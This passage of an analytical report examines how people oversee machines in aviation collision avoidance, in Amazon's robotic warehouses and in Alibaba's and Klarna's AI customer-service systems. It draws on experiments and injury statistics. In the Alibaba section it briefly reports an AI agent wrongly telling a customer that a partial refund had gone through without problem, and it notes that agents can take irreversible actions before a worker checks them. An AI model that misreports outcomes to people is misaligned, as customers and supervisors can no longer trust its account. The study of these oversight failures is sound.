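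The controller in Japan addressed the wrong aircraft, and the controller in the Überlingen collision acted too late. But in both cases, one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Japan asked ICAO to address the problem, but the rules were still ambiguous when the Tupolev and the Boeing collided.

### Giving the machine's order precedence

In late 2003, ICAO made clear that crews must follow a TCAS order even if a controller tells them otherwise. According to the pilots' network OPSGROUP, the exception is when obeying would put the aircraft in greater danger, such as from terrain or a stall.

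This rule removes the conflict of authority while keeping people in the system. Controllers still direct traffic and pilots still fly, but TCAS takes precedence in the last half-minute or so before a possible collision. The rule works even when the controller doesn't know what TCAS has ordered, because the crew hears both instructions and knows which to follow. But it doesn't make the situation easier for the controller to understand, so it reduces the potential harm more than the oversight burden.

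Crews often don't carry out the orders correctly. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, used radar data covering nine million flight hours to check how crews responded. They classified only 38% of orders as followed, while in 58% of cases the crew didn't follow the order or flew the opposite way. Crews did markedly better 12 seconds after the order, but were still flying almost a third of orders incorrectly. OPSGROUP reports that 34% of aircraft manoeuvred in the wrong direction.

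Pilots were no better at following plain orders to climb or descend, like those at Überlingen. FlightGlobal reports that compliance never exceeded 30%, however long the order lasted. About half the pilots didn't reach the required vertical speed, and up to 22% moved in the opposite direction.

A crew that climbs too slowly counts as non-compliant but still helps to separate the aircraft, so putting 38% into the formula above wouldn't show that the rule has failed. Another estimate is that crews don't follow about 11% of orders, so the figure depends heavily on how strictly researchers define compliance. EUROCONTROL acknowledged that its study couldn't directly determine how incorrect responses affect safety, and *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* didn't examine why crews responded as they did. We also don't know how often crews complied before the rule changed,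 so these figures can't show how much the change helped.

The study also found that about 50 aircraft a day flew for longer than permitted in a mode that gives warnings but no orders, so a rule about whose order takes priority doesn't help their crews.

Manufacturers have responded with more automation. Airbus offers one function that helps crews follow TCAS orders through the autopilot and flight director, and another that reduces the number of orders in congested airspace.

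### How much work mixed traffic makes

Überlingen shows how mixed authority can cause harm, but experiments are better evidence of how hard controllers have to work when aircraft are equipped differently. Most trainees in Forest and Hansman's simulation ranked the half-upgraded fleet hardest. The trainees rated their confidence in an aircraft's displayed position at 4.11 out of 5 for the new equipment and 2.44 for the old.

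Controllers can also forget steps when different aircraft need different procedures. In European simulations where about half the aircraft could help manage their own spacing, controllers reported a risk of forgetting to assign a final-approach speed to the others, because the equipped aircraft didn't need one.

Errors may be most common when one kind of aircraft is rare. In *Cognitive and operational implications of non-homogeneous aircraft equipage for aviation system transformation*, Pina tested mixed separation standards and found higher error rates when very few aircraft had the new equipment. Pina suggests that participants kept thinking in ways that suited uniform traffic. This fits Furth's guess that trouble on the roads peaks when a small share of vehicles is automated, before people have adapted. But Kopardekar and colleagues describe a closely related experiment from the same laboratory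 as very low in realism, with only 10 aircraft.

The NASA simulation by Kopardekar and colleagues, in which software kept the automated aircraft apart, is evidence for the opposite conclusion. Afterwards, the controllers and the supervisors who had monitored them estimated how many unequipped aircraft a controller could safely manage.

| Automated aircraft in the sector | Safe number of unequipped aircraft, Kansas City | Safe number of unequipped aircraft, Indianapolis |
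| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 17 | 17 |
| 15 | 16 | 15 |
| 30 | 13 | 11 |
| 45 | 10 | 9 |

Adding 45 automated aircraft took about as much of a controller's capacity as adding seven or eight unequipped ones, so each automated aircraft required roughly a sixth as much effort. This roughly separates the effect of mixing from that of heavier traffic. If 15 of the 17 unequipped aircraft in a full sector became automated, the controller would have two unequipped aircraft left, and the automated ones would add as much work as one or two more. On these figures, the controller's work would fall with each aircraft converted, with no peak in between.

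The estimates are based on only a few people and assume that the automation works reliably. Safety margins also shrank as traffic grew. With no automated aircraft, no two aircraft came closer than the rules allowed, but with 45 automated aircraft, this happened on average once per run in the Kansas City sector and twice in the Indianapolis sector.

Controllers' workload ratings during the runs, on a scale from 1 to 7, also suggest that moderate mixing is manageable. Workload was significantly higher with 30 or 45 automated aircraft than with none, but not with 15. The number of unequipped aircraft mattered more than the number of automated ones, especially when the unequipped aircraft were climbing, descending or away from their planned route. In the debriefing, controllers said they could safely handle at most three aircraft in those states if they had to monitor separation themselves.

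The results probably differ because the trainees still had to direct every aircraft, whereas the NASA software took over most of the work for the automated ones.

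## Robots and people in Amazon's warehouses

The drivers and air traffic controllers in the earlier sections supervised machines. People and robots also share a task in Amazon's robotic warehouses, but there software monitors the people. Journalists, unions, academics and Amazon have all compared injury rates at sites with and without robots. Their comparisons measure harm to workers, but they also show how a safety measure can go out of date when machines change a job.

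### How robots and people divide the work

In a warehouse without robots, workers often walk 10 to 20 miles a day to fetch items. In one with robots, workers stand at fixed stations, and wheeled robots bring them tall racks of goods. The workers either fill the racks or pick customers' orders from them for packing. Anway, writing on the labour-law blog OnLabor, describes Candace Dixon's job filling racks. She unpacked each product, squatted or climbed a stepladder to put it away, and scanned its new location. When a rack was full, she pressed a button, and one robot took it away while another brought the next.

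Dixon had to put away an item every 11 seconds. After two months and nearly 100,000 items, she had bulging discs and chronic back pain, which her doctor attributed entirely to the job.

Robots and people rarely move through the same space. Fortune (2019) reported that the robots drive behind a chain-link fence, and that a worker who goes in to pick up a fallen toy wears a belt that makes the nearest robots stop and the others slow down or change route. The fence helps prevent collisions, but it doesn't reduce the strain of working at a station.

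The journalism outlet Reveal found in 2020 that workers in traditional warehouses had to handle about 100 items an hour, and those in robotic ones as many as 400, according to Carrier Management. A quota can rise that much without anyone moving much faster. If each item takes 25 seconds of walking and 11 of handling, a worker gets through 100 an hour. If robots remove the walking, the same worker can handle about 327 at the same speed, but has to bend and reach more than three times as often and no longer has the walk as a break. Like the operators Bainbridge described, these workers are left with the tasks that designers couldn't automate, in this case bending, reaching and gripping.

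Software enforces the pace of work. According to a union-backed report that Anway cites, a timer starts each time a worker handles an item and runs until the next one. Amazon counts gaps as "time off task", for which managers can punish workers. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of Amazon workers, suggests that call centres may be the only workplaces that rely on this kind of monitoring as heavily as warehouses do. The handheld scanners show managers how fast people work but don't record their back pain.

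### Early comparisons of injury rates

Reveal analysed internal records from 2016 to 2019 for more than 150 Amazon warehouses. It found that serious injuries were about 50% more frequent at sites with robots, according to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020). Verdict reported that this comparison was between warehouses of the most common type, so the gap doesn't simply reflect a difference between, say, warehouses and delivery depots.

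Serious injury rates varied widely between sites. Engadget reported a rate of 22 serious injuries in 2019 at one site near Seattle. In Tracy, California, the rate nearly quadrupled in the four years after robots arrived. Permanent differences between sites can't explain that increase, because it occurred at a single site, but order volumes and staffing may have changed over the same years.

The Strategic Organizing Center, a union-backed group, used data that Amazon reports to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator. It found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, 54% more than at sites without robots, which implies a rate of about 5.1 at the latter.

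In 2015, OSHA sent Amazon a hazard letter about a robotic warehouse in New Jersey, where employees bent repeatedly and stood through shifts of up to 10 hours. The agency recommended extra rest breaks or rotating people between tasks. According to Reveal, Amazon continued to put productivity first, and by the end of 2016 its robotic warehouses had higher injury rates than its traditional ones.

Amazon disputed Reveal's use of the term "serious injury" and said that the recovery time it gives workers inflated the numbers. It later published its own comparison, which found that recordable injuries, the broad category that employers must log, were 15% less frequent at robotic sites than at others in 2022, and injuries that led to time off work were 18% less frequent. Retail Brew's *Amazon says new robots will improve safety. Critics aren’t so sure* (2023) reports both figures.

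Amazon's figures and Reveal's could both be right, even for the same year. Suppose, as an invented example, that warehouses for small goods have 6 injuries per 100 workers if they use robots and 4 if they don't, while warehouses for bulky goods use no robots and have 10. Among small-goods warehouses, the injury rate is 50% higher at those with robots. But if half the workers at sites without robots handle bulky goods, those sites average 7 injuries per 100 workers, and the rate at sites with robots is 14% lower. Comparing all robotic sites with all others is therefore of little use unless the two groups do similar work.

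### Fewer severe injuries, more minor ones

The most careful comparison is *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood, 2023). It uses data from more than 140 Amazon warehouses in the United States between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* splits injuries by severity. Severe injuries, such as broken bones and traumatic falls, make people miss work. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains, strains and problems from repetitive motion, often lead to reassignment or lighter duties, but not to missed work. Robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries than traditional ones and 77% more non-severe injuries.

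Both effects make sense if robots take over heavy lifting and long walks while the remaining work becomes faster and more repetitive. Ravindran and colleagues concluded that the faster pace explained at least part of the increase in non-severe injuries.

The study used a triple-difference design, which extends a simpler method called difference-in-differences. Suppose injuries at a robotic site rise from 6 in a normal month to 9 in a busy one, while injuries at a traditional site rise from 5 to 6. The robotic site's increase is larger by 2, and something that adds the same number of injuries every month, such as an awkward building, can't explain the gap. A triple difference adds a third comparison to rule out more alternative explanations.

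Non-severe injuries at robotic sites rose most around the winter holidays and Amazon's Prime Day sale. This supports the pace explanation, because orders increase in a busy week while the robots stay the same. Amazon also hires seasonal workers for the holidays, and their inexperience could explain part of the increase, though it should affect traditional sites too.

The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. People at robotic sites described the work as "not physically exhausting" and preferred it to the older warehouses. They also said they sometimes had to pick two to three times as many items, and that the repetition made some of them burn out and others "zone out". People who post about their jobs aren't a random sample, but these posts contain both praise and complaints and match the injury data.

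### Why the comparisons disagree about serious injuries

Reveal found 50% more serious injuries at robotic sites, while Ravindran and colleagues found 40% fewer severe ones. Much of this conflict probably comes from different definitions. According to a Verge article mirrored on techyes, Reveal counted an injury as serious if it led to days off or job restrictions. A worker moved to lighter duties because of a strained wrist would therefore count as seriously injured for Reveal but not as severely injured for Ravindran and colleagues.

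The table applies the study's two percentages to three invented warehouses. Each starts with 8 injuries per 100 workers, counting only injuries that lead to days off or light duties.

| Days-off injuries, without → with robots | Light-duty injuries, without → with robots | Change in the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 → 1.2 | 6 → 10.6 | +48% |
| 4 → 2.4 | 4 → 7.1 | +19% |
| 6 → 3.6 | 2 → 3.5 | −11% |

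If about a quarter of the injuries at traditional sites led to days off, the study's percentages would almost exactly reproduce Reveal's result. The real share may have been different, in which case other causes would have to explain the rest of the gap. Reveal compared raw rates, whereas Ravindran and colleagues tried to control for other differences between sites. Their data also include 2020, when the pandemic changed the number of orders and working conditions.

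Amazon's figures for 2022 are harder to reconcile with the study. According to Amazon, recordable injuries were 15% less frequent at robotic sites, and injuries that led to time off were 18% less frequent. Injuries without time off must then also have been less frequent, unless more than five in six injuries led to time off. The study found that injuries without time off were 77% more frequent at robotic sites. Amazon may have improved the jobs after 2020, or its comparison may have mixed different kinds of warehouse.

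Amazon's injury records are also in dispute. In a December 2024 report, the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees US labour policy, accused Amazon of manipulating the data to make its warehouses look safer.

Part of the shift from severe to minor injuries could also come from how managers assign work to injured people. Someone with a sprained ankle stays at home if every available job involves walking, but may keep working if there is a job at a fixed station. If robotic sites have more such jobs, the same sprain could count as minor there and severe at other sites. Amazon's objection about recovery time also rests on the fact that the category depends on company policy as well as on the injury. But reclassification alone would leave the total number of injuries unchanged, and it doesn't easily explain why minor injuries rise in busy weeks.

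### What a count of lost workdays misses

Safety statistics often focus on injuries that cause missed workdays. A regulator who used only that measure would see a 40% drop at the robotic sites and miss the 77% rise in other injuries. In the middle row of the table, the lost-workday rate falls from 4 to 2.4 per 100 workers, while the total injury rate rises from 8 to 9.5. A manager who looked only at the lost-workday rate might decide there was room to raise the quota.

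Lost workdays were a reasonable measure of harm when falls and heavy loads were the main dangers, but became a poor one when robots took over much of the lifting and walking. This makes oversight harder even if total harm stays the same, because someone has to notice that the typical injury has changed and start counting something else. Overseers may have to do this again each time a new generation of machines changes the job.

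Strain injuries are also hard to see because they build up slowly. Dixon's back deteriorated over two months, and hers was one of 422 injuries that her warehouse recorded that year. A sudden accident is easier to see. In December 2018, an automated machine in a New Jersey warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, which sent 24 workers to hospital, one of them in critical condition, and an official investigation followed. Even so, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares such incidents with companies' financial filings, found no mention of any harm from AI in Amazon's annual reports before or after the accident.

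The law is also vaguer about physical strain than about many other hazards. Brugger (2023) explains that OSHA regulates ergonomic hazards through its general duty clause, which broadly requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious dangers. An inspector must therefore argue that a particular pace or posture is dangerous, which is harder than showing that a chemical exceeds a fixed limit. Penalties can also be small. In 2023, the US Department of Labor fined Amazon $60,269 over allegedly unsafe conditions at warehouses in three states.

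Asking workers can uncover injuries missing from the records. In a 2023 survey by the University of Illinois Chicago, 41% of 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers said they had been injured on the job. The researchers recruited respondents through targeted advertising, and an Amazon spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that it was "a survey done on social media, by groups with an ulterior motive". Injured workers may well have been more likely to respond, so 41% is a poor estimate of how common injuries are. A survey that sampled workers at random at both kinds of site would be much more useful.

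### Newer robots and fewer people

Amazon has changed its robots faster than researchers have measured their effects. It had more than 200,000 mobile robots in 2019. By November 2026, it had well over a million robots of all kinds and roughly as many employees, according to *Amazon's HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans* (Koetsier, 2026). The study by Ravindran and colleagues ends in 2020, and Amazon's 2022 figures seem to be the latest public comparison of its robotic and traditional sites.

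Some newer machines are designed to reduce injuries that the older ones didn't prevent. Sequoia, which Amazon introduced in 2023, brings goods to a workstation where people can keep their hands between mid-thigh and mid-chest height. That should reduce squatting and reaching, which matters because strains and similar disorders accounted for 55% of Amazon's recordable injuries in 2022. Sequoia doesn't by itself slow the pace of work. Amazon withdraws other machines before anyone can study them. It presented Blue Jay, which coordinates several robotic arms, in October 2025 and had stopped using it by the following February, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025).

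Company-wide injury rates are more recent but can't isolate the effect of robots. *Amazon Says Its Injury Rates Are Down* (Fanger, 2024) reported that Amazon announced a lower rate for 2023, while an outside review still found the rate to be the highest in the industry. But robots aren't the only difference between Amazon and its competitors. The Senate committee found that Amazon emphasizes speed throughout its network, so its traditional sites may also be more dangerous than other companies' warehouses.

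These comparisons cover warehouses with no robots and warehouses with some, but none that are fully automated, so the data alone can't show a peak at partial automation. A fully automated warehouse would have no workers, however, and so no worker injuries. If partial automation increases the number of injuries at a site, that number must therefore peak before full automation.

The total number of minor injuries depends on staffing. With 77% more minor injuries per worker, a robotic warehouse has more in total than a traditional one if it employs at least 57% as many people. But if each worker also handles two to three times as many items, there are about 12% to 41% fewer minor injuries per item. A company that ships a fixed number of parcels would then have fewer minor injuries overall, but each remaining worker would face a higher risk of strain. Similarly, in the encounter formula, the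 risk to each remaining human driver rose while the average risk fell.

Another study, of high-hazard industries across the United States, suggests that robots don't necessarily increase minor injuries. ACSH's *Robots, and Our Physical and Mental Health* reports that an increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers was associated with 12 fewer injuries per 1,000 full-time workers, mostly injuries that led to days off, restricted work or a transfer. The robots also reduced workers' exposure to physically intensive work by about 6%. A factory robot that takes over the most strenuous task may have a very different effect from a warehouse robot that gives a person more strenuous work.

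As warehouses need fewer people at the stations, the typical injury may change again. IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (October 2026) reported that workers at the Tracy site, which now uses hundreds of robots for repetitive tasks, were moving into technical roles. *Sick of Robots*, a 2025 study of industrial robots and sick leave, found that robots increased absences for muscle and joint problems among blue-collar workers. Absences for injuries rose significantly only among technical staff, and those at risk were most often service and maintenance engineers, who work in direct contact with the machines. This is only a hint about conditions in a nearly unstaffed warehouse. But if the few remaining people mostly repair robots, sudden accidents could again matter more than strain, and lost workdays could again be a useful measure.

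## Customer service shared between AI agents and people

Customer service workers increasingly monitor software, the reverse of the arrangement in Amazon's warehouses. An AI agent talks to the customer, and a human worker takes over if the conversation goes wrong. This transfer, called escalation, is like the handover from a car to its driver. The worker has more time than a driver does, but the customer may already be angry.

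Chat systems store every message, so researchers can see when a person took over and how the conversation ended. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses such records to analyse a randomised experiment on Taobao, the main online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba.

### How Alibaba divided the work

In 2024 Taobao had about 38,000 remote customer-service workers, who were paid per chat and usually handled about three at once. That May, Alibaba developed an AI agent based on a large language model. It could identify a customer's problem, ask follow-up questions and apply a solution from the company's standard procedures. Alibaba gave it only standardised problems, often about payments or promotions. These problems made up 5.8% of the chats in the experiment.

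A worker was still responsible for each of these AI-eligible chats and could watch it and take over at any time. Workers couldn't watch everything, so two algorithms also monitored the chats. One looked for signs of frustration in the customer's messages, and the other checked whether the customer had started asking for something the AI couldn't do. Either could transfer the chat to the worker, who then had to finish it.

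In one example, a customer had paid 653 but received a refund of only 598. The AI apologised but said the refund had gone through without any problem. A worker took over, found that the refund request had left out a service fee, and refunded the rest.

The experiment ran from 15 to 31 August 2024 and involved 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly chose 302 workers to supervise the AI agent on eligible chats while handling their other chats themselves. The remaining 345 handled every chat without the agent. Wang and colleagues compared how the two groups' results had changed since early August, when neither group had the agent.

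### Lower ratings on some chats, higher ratings on the rest

A repeat contact is when a customer comes back about the same problem within seven days. This happened after 43% of chats. Customers could also rate a chat from 1 to 5.

| Chats | Share | Change in duration | Change in repeat contacts | Change in rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-eligible | 5.8% | −16.8% | Not significant | −0.412 |
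| All others | 94.2% | −1.8% | Not significant | +0.091 |
| All chats | 100% | −3.2% | Not significant | Not significant |

A drop of 0.412 is equivalent to about one customer in ten giving the lowest rating instead of the highest. The AI may also have left a few more problems unsolved. When Wang and colleagues analysed the data by the hour instead of by the day, they found that repeat contacts on AI-eligible chats rose by a significant 2.5 percentage points.

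The improvement in the other chats is more surprising, because the AI had no part in them. These chats were about 8 seconds shorter for workers who had the AI agent. Those workers switched away from them less often and spent about 6 fewer seconds away from each one, so most of the gain in speed seems to come from fewer interruptions. The number of chats they had open at once didn't change.

This is the closest the experiment comes to measuring the oversight burden. Watching the AI and sometimes taking over apparently required less attention than handling the same chats personally. But nobody asked the workers how demanding supervision was, and they may also have had a financial reason to neglect it. Alibaba adjusted pay for ordinary chats with a quality bonus but seems to have paid a flat rate for AI-eligible ones.

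The small gain on ordinary chats outweighed the larger loss on AI-eligible chats because ordinary chats were much more common. Weighting the two changes by their shares of chats gives an average gain of about 0.06 points. This is close to the 0.055 points that Wang and colleagues measured across all chats, a gain they couldn't distinguish from zero. If the gain and loss per chat stayed the same, the average rating would fall below the all-human level once the AI took on more than about 18% of chats. That threshold is only illustrative, because giving the AI a larger share of chats would also free more of the workers' attention.

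### Four ways a chat could end

Wang and colleagues then looked more closely at 11,069 chats that the AI had started. They sorted them by how they ended and matched each one with a similar chat handled by a worker without the AI.

| How the chat ended | Share | Duration, as published | Duration, converted | Repeat contacts | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical escalation by the algorithm | 44.1% | +19.1% | +21% | Not significant | Not significant |
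| Emotional escalation by the algorithm | 8.6% | +40.8% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Worker took over first | 12.3% | +9.5% | +10% | −3.2 points | −0.524 |
| AI finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −48% | Not significant | −0.858 |

The published percentages are differences in logarithms, which are close to ordinary percentages only when they are small. A logarithmic difference of −0.646, for instance, means that a chat took 52% (e^−0.646) as long as its human-handled match. The published reduction of 16.8% for all AI-eligible chats is about 15.5% as an ordinary percentage.

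The AI finished only about a third of the chats it started. An algorithm triggered 81% of the takeovers by human workers, and workers stepped in before the algorithm did in the other 19%.

Technical escalations worked well. They took longer, because the AI's failed attempt came before the worker's successful one, but customers didn't rate them noticeably lower or come back more often. This comparison included only 1,667 rated chats, so ratings could have fallen by up to about 0.18 points.

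Chats passed between the AI and a person took longer than chats that either one handled from start to finish. But chats were passed on because they were already going badly, so the comparison doesn't show that sharing the work made them longer. If the AI had kept them, it might have taken even longer or never solved the problem.

The matching has a similar weakness. It paired chats by how they began, including the type of problem, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message and the worker's past performance. But each emotional escalation was matched with an ordinary chat that started the same way, and an emotional escalation is by definition a chat in which the customer later became frustrated or suspicious. Some of these customers would have become frustrated with a person too, so 0.928 probably overstates the harm done by the AI and the handover. The chats that the AI finished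 alone mostly had no obvious trouble, so 0.858 is probably an underestimate.

### Where the lower ratings came from

We can use these figures to roughly estimate how much of the overall loss came from handovers, by multiplying each group's rating loss by its share of chats and counting technical escalations as zero. Wang and colleagues didn't make this calculation.

| How the chat ended | Calculation | Contribution to the average rating |
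| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical escalation | 0.441 × 0 | 0 |
| Emotional escalation | 0.086 × −0.928 | −0.08 |
| Worker took over first | 0.123 × −0.524 | −0.06 |
| AI finished alone | 0.350 × −0.858 | −0.30 |
| Total | | −0.44 |

The total is close to the measured loss of 0.412, and about two thirds of it comes from chats without a handover. Weighting the groups by their number of rated chats gives almost the same total and puts the share from chats without a handover at 62%. The likely bias in the matching makes this share too low, if anything. The same method fits duration less well. It predicts chats about 9% shorter than human ones, while the actual figure is 15.5%, so the close match for ratings may be partly luck.

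The lower ratings therefore came mainly from chats that the AI handled by itself, not from mixing people and AI. Wang and colleagues suspect that the AI's style of communication was to blame, because these customers came back no more often than those served by people. Some of them may also have been frustrated without the algorithms or the worker noticing. Part of the drop in ratings would then be due to a failure of oversight, but the ratings alone can't show how much.

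For this AI agent, ratings were best with people alone and worse with a mix of the two, and they would probably have been worst with the AI alone. Dissatisfaction therefore did not peak at partial automation.

A better AI agent could change that. If customers liked the chats it finished alone as much as chats with people, but handovers stayed as they were, a loss of about 0.14 points would remain, all from chats that changed hands. The mixture would have lower ratings than either people or AI alone. A better agent would presumably also annoy fewer customers before a handover, so the loss might be smaller.

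### Why late takeovers go badly

Judging from the published averages, emotional escalations came after the AI and the customer had exchanged nearly seven rounds of messages, while technical escalations came after only about three. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative did so after three or four rounds. By the time the algorithm detected frustration, the customer had often spent more than half the chat with an AI that wasn't helping.

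Workers also put less effort into these chats. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after an emotional escalation, compared with 10.0 after a technical one. A language model scored their messages, and its scores agreed with those of human raters in more than 90% of the chats checked. Based on the model's scores, workers took the initiative, for instance by explaining something without being asked, in 44% of emotional escalations and 58% of technical ones. They also asked fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions in emotional escalations, but showed about as much empathy as in technical ones.

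Wang and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, in which people give up after learning that effort makes no difference. Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, explains in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers try less because they know how hard it is to turn a bad experience around.

Reduced effort is probably only part of the explanation, because most of the differences are modest. An angry customer may also write less, which leaves the worker less to answer. Anyone who takes over a conversation late will have a smaller share of it, though Wang and colleagues count the worker's smaller share as another sign of low effort. The flat rate of pay may matter too, since a worker who earned the same for a quick chat as for a long argument had little reason to persist.

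Earlier takeovers seem to help, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Ratings were 0.40 points better after workers stepped in first than after emotional escalations. The two comparisons include only 418 and 446 rated chats, so this difference could easily be due to chance. The difference in repeat contacts, about 9 percentage points, is much less likely to be due to chance. Workers also chose which chats to take over and may have chosen those they thought they could save.

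Even if we take the 0.40 points at face value, better timing would recover only about 8% of the loss in average rating. Emotional escalations were 8.6% of the AI's chats, so handling all of them as well as the ones workers took over first would raise the average by about 0.035 points. A more sensitive alarm would also interrupt chats that the AI would have finished alone, and workers would have to complete them.

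### Catching up, and showing the customer that a person has arrived

A worker who takes over has to find out what has already happened, often while two other customers are waiting. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes three current products that help with this. Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce pass on the conversation history, and Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary. As far as the descriptions show, none of them checks whether the worker has understood what was passed on. In the refund example, a summary saying the AI had confirmed the refund would have been accurate, but it could have led a hurried worker to repeat the mistake.

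The customer also has to recognise that a person is now answering. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a year-long experiment by Zhang and Narayandas with 138 human customer-service agents and over 250,000 conversations. Agents who received AI-written suggestions replied 22% faster, and their messages showed more empathy. But when a chatbot had already failed the customer, very fast replies made customers suspect they were still talking to a bot. Slower replies helped rebuild their trust. A company that rewards its workers for fast replies could therefore make its handovers worse.

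Suggestions of this kind are another way to share a conversation, with the worker in charge throughout and no handover. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied such an assistant at Alibaba in *Generative AI in Action*. At the start of a chat about a return, refund or similar issue, it drafted a diagnosis and a solution, which the worker could use, edit or ignore. On average, chats became faster and ratings rose, while repeat contacts within three days didn't change significantly.

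However, the fifth of workers who had previously received the highest ratings did worse. Their ratings fell and more customers came back. They trusted the drafts less and used them less often than their colleagues did, so blind reliance on the AI is probably not the cause. When they did use a draft, they later spent more time away from the chat and replied more slowly. Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted routines that had worked well.

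The two Alibaba experiments covered different kinds of chat, so we can't compare their results directly. But ratings rose when the AI drafted messages for workers and fell when it talked to customers itself while workers supervised. We therefore can't predict customer satisfaction well from how much of the work is automated unless we also know how people and AI divide each conversation.

### Specialised supervisors or combined roles

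Wang and colleagues discuss two ways to organise supervision. In a specialised design, some workers only watch the AI and take over its chats, while others handle the remaining customers. Specialists might notice trouble earlier and respond more willingly, but they could lose touch with ordinary customer problems, much as Bainbridge argued that operators lose skills they no longer practise. They would also spend their days with customers the AI has already disappointed.

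Emotional escalations made up about 13% of takeovers at Alibaba, so a specialist would face one in every seven or eight chats they took over. Workers who combined supervision with ordinary chats faced one in only about every 200 chats. Lu asks "who wants that?" about constant exposure to angry customers, and suggests giving specialists extra training, incentives and recognition.

In a combined design, like the one in the experiment, the same workers supervise the AI and handle their own customers. They keep their skills and meet fewer angry customers, but they may be busy with another customer when the AI starts to fail. Wang and colleagues count the better ratings on ordinary chats as an advantage of this design, but conclude that neither design is better in every respect.

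The experiment tested only combined roles, so the benefits of specialisation are a conjecture. It is also unclear whether specialisation would lose the gain on ordinary chats. The AI frees some labour in either case, and a company with specialists could use that labour to give its other workers fewer customers at once. A fair test would randomly assign workers to one design or the other, with the same total staff in each. It would have to last much longer than 17 days, because exhaustion and loss of skill are unlikely to show up that quickly.

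The choice also depends on how many chats the AI handles. When it handles only 6%, a full-time supervisor would have to cover the AI's chats with many workers' customers. At a higher share, specialisation is easier to arrange, but more people have to do the unpleasant part of the work.

### Klarna's partial return to people

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers buy now and pay later, automated much more of its customer service than Alibaba did in the experiment. In February 2024, Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11 and made 25% fewer repeat inquiries. They were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents.

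That last figure could hide worse service by the AI if it handled easier questions than people did. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, later told CX Dive that customers had often called with simple questions, such as whether they had paid. Suppose human agents score 4.5 on simple questions and 3.5 on difficult ones. If an AI answers only the simple questions and scores 3.5, it matches the human agents who answer the difficult ones, even though it scores a full point lower than they would on simple questions. Alibaba's experiment avoids this problem because it compared AI-eligible chats with other AI-eligible chats.

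In May 2025, Siemiatkowski said Klarna had put too much weight on cost and ended up with "lower quality" (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). Customers would now always be able to reach a person. Klarna began recruiting freelancers who could choose their own hours and work from home, and it hoped eventually to replace its thousands of outsourced workers.

Klarna gave customers a way to reach a person while its AI took on more work. Many reports treated the change as a retreat from AI, and Tuck School of Business writes that Klarna scaled its system down. But Klarna's spokesperson told CX Dive that the chatbot still handled two thirds of inquiries, and told Fortune that "we're very much still AI-first". The new programme had two human agents at the time, and Klarna still wasn't replacing employees who left. By that November, the AI was doing the work of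 853 human agents and had saved about $60 million, according to CXM (2025).

Klarna's chatbot may have had fewer late handovers than Alibaba's. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested it in 2024, found that it recited the company's documents and quickly passed him to a person. He called it "underwhelming" and basically a filter in front of customer support. But customers have less time to get frustrated with a limited chatbot that hands them over early than with one that attempts more and hands them over late. Klarna's published figures don't show how often customers reached a person or how those conversations went.

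In February 2026, Klarna reported that its headcount had fallen by 49% since the end of 2022, which it attributed to productivity gains from AI. The same month, Siemiatkowski said that a growing share of the remaining staff would support customers (Mukherjee, 2026, *Sweden's Klarna surpasses $1 billion in fourth-quarter revenue*). These statements are compatible, because a company that halves its staff and doubles the share who work with customers still has the same number of people in customer service.

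In November 2026, Klarna opened a waiting list for another AI assistant, which handles shopping, returns and restaurant bookings (*From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026). Klarna has kept both AI and people in its customer service for almost three years while expanding what the AI does.

### Stronger agents that can change orders themselves

The AI agent in the Alibaba experiment is now more than two years old, and current models are far more capable. A better agent would probably need fewer technical escalations, which were the most common kind but did the least harm to ratings. Its effect on emotional escalations is harder to predict, because it might frustrate fewer customers or it might keep a conversation going for longer before a person steps in. Alibaba gave the original system to all its workers the day after the experiment ended, so no control group remained to show how the effects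 changed over time.

Newer agents can also do more damage than agents that only answer questions, because they issue refunds, cancel orders and change bookings themselves. A mistaken cancellation may be impossible to undo by the time a worker sees it, so the check has to come before the agent acts. Customer frustration is a poor warning sign for these mistakes, because the customer may not notice one until the wrong parcel arrives.

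Chen, Liu and Yu (2026), in *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?*, tested a way to do this without sending every request through extra checks. Their system looks for requests in which several instructions or records could conflict. A customer might want to exchange an item if a certain colour is in stock and get a refund otherwise, or change their mind just before the agent places an order. Simple requests take the normal route. For difficult ones, the agent clarifies what the customer wants, and a separate step checks, before each change takes effect, that the agent has the right order, is changing the right items and can still carry out the later steps.

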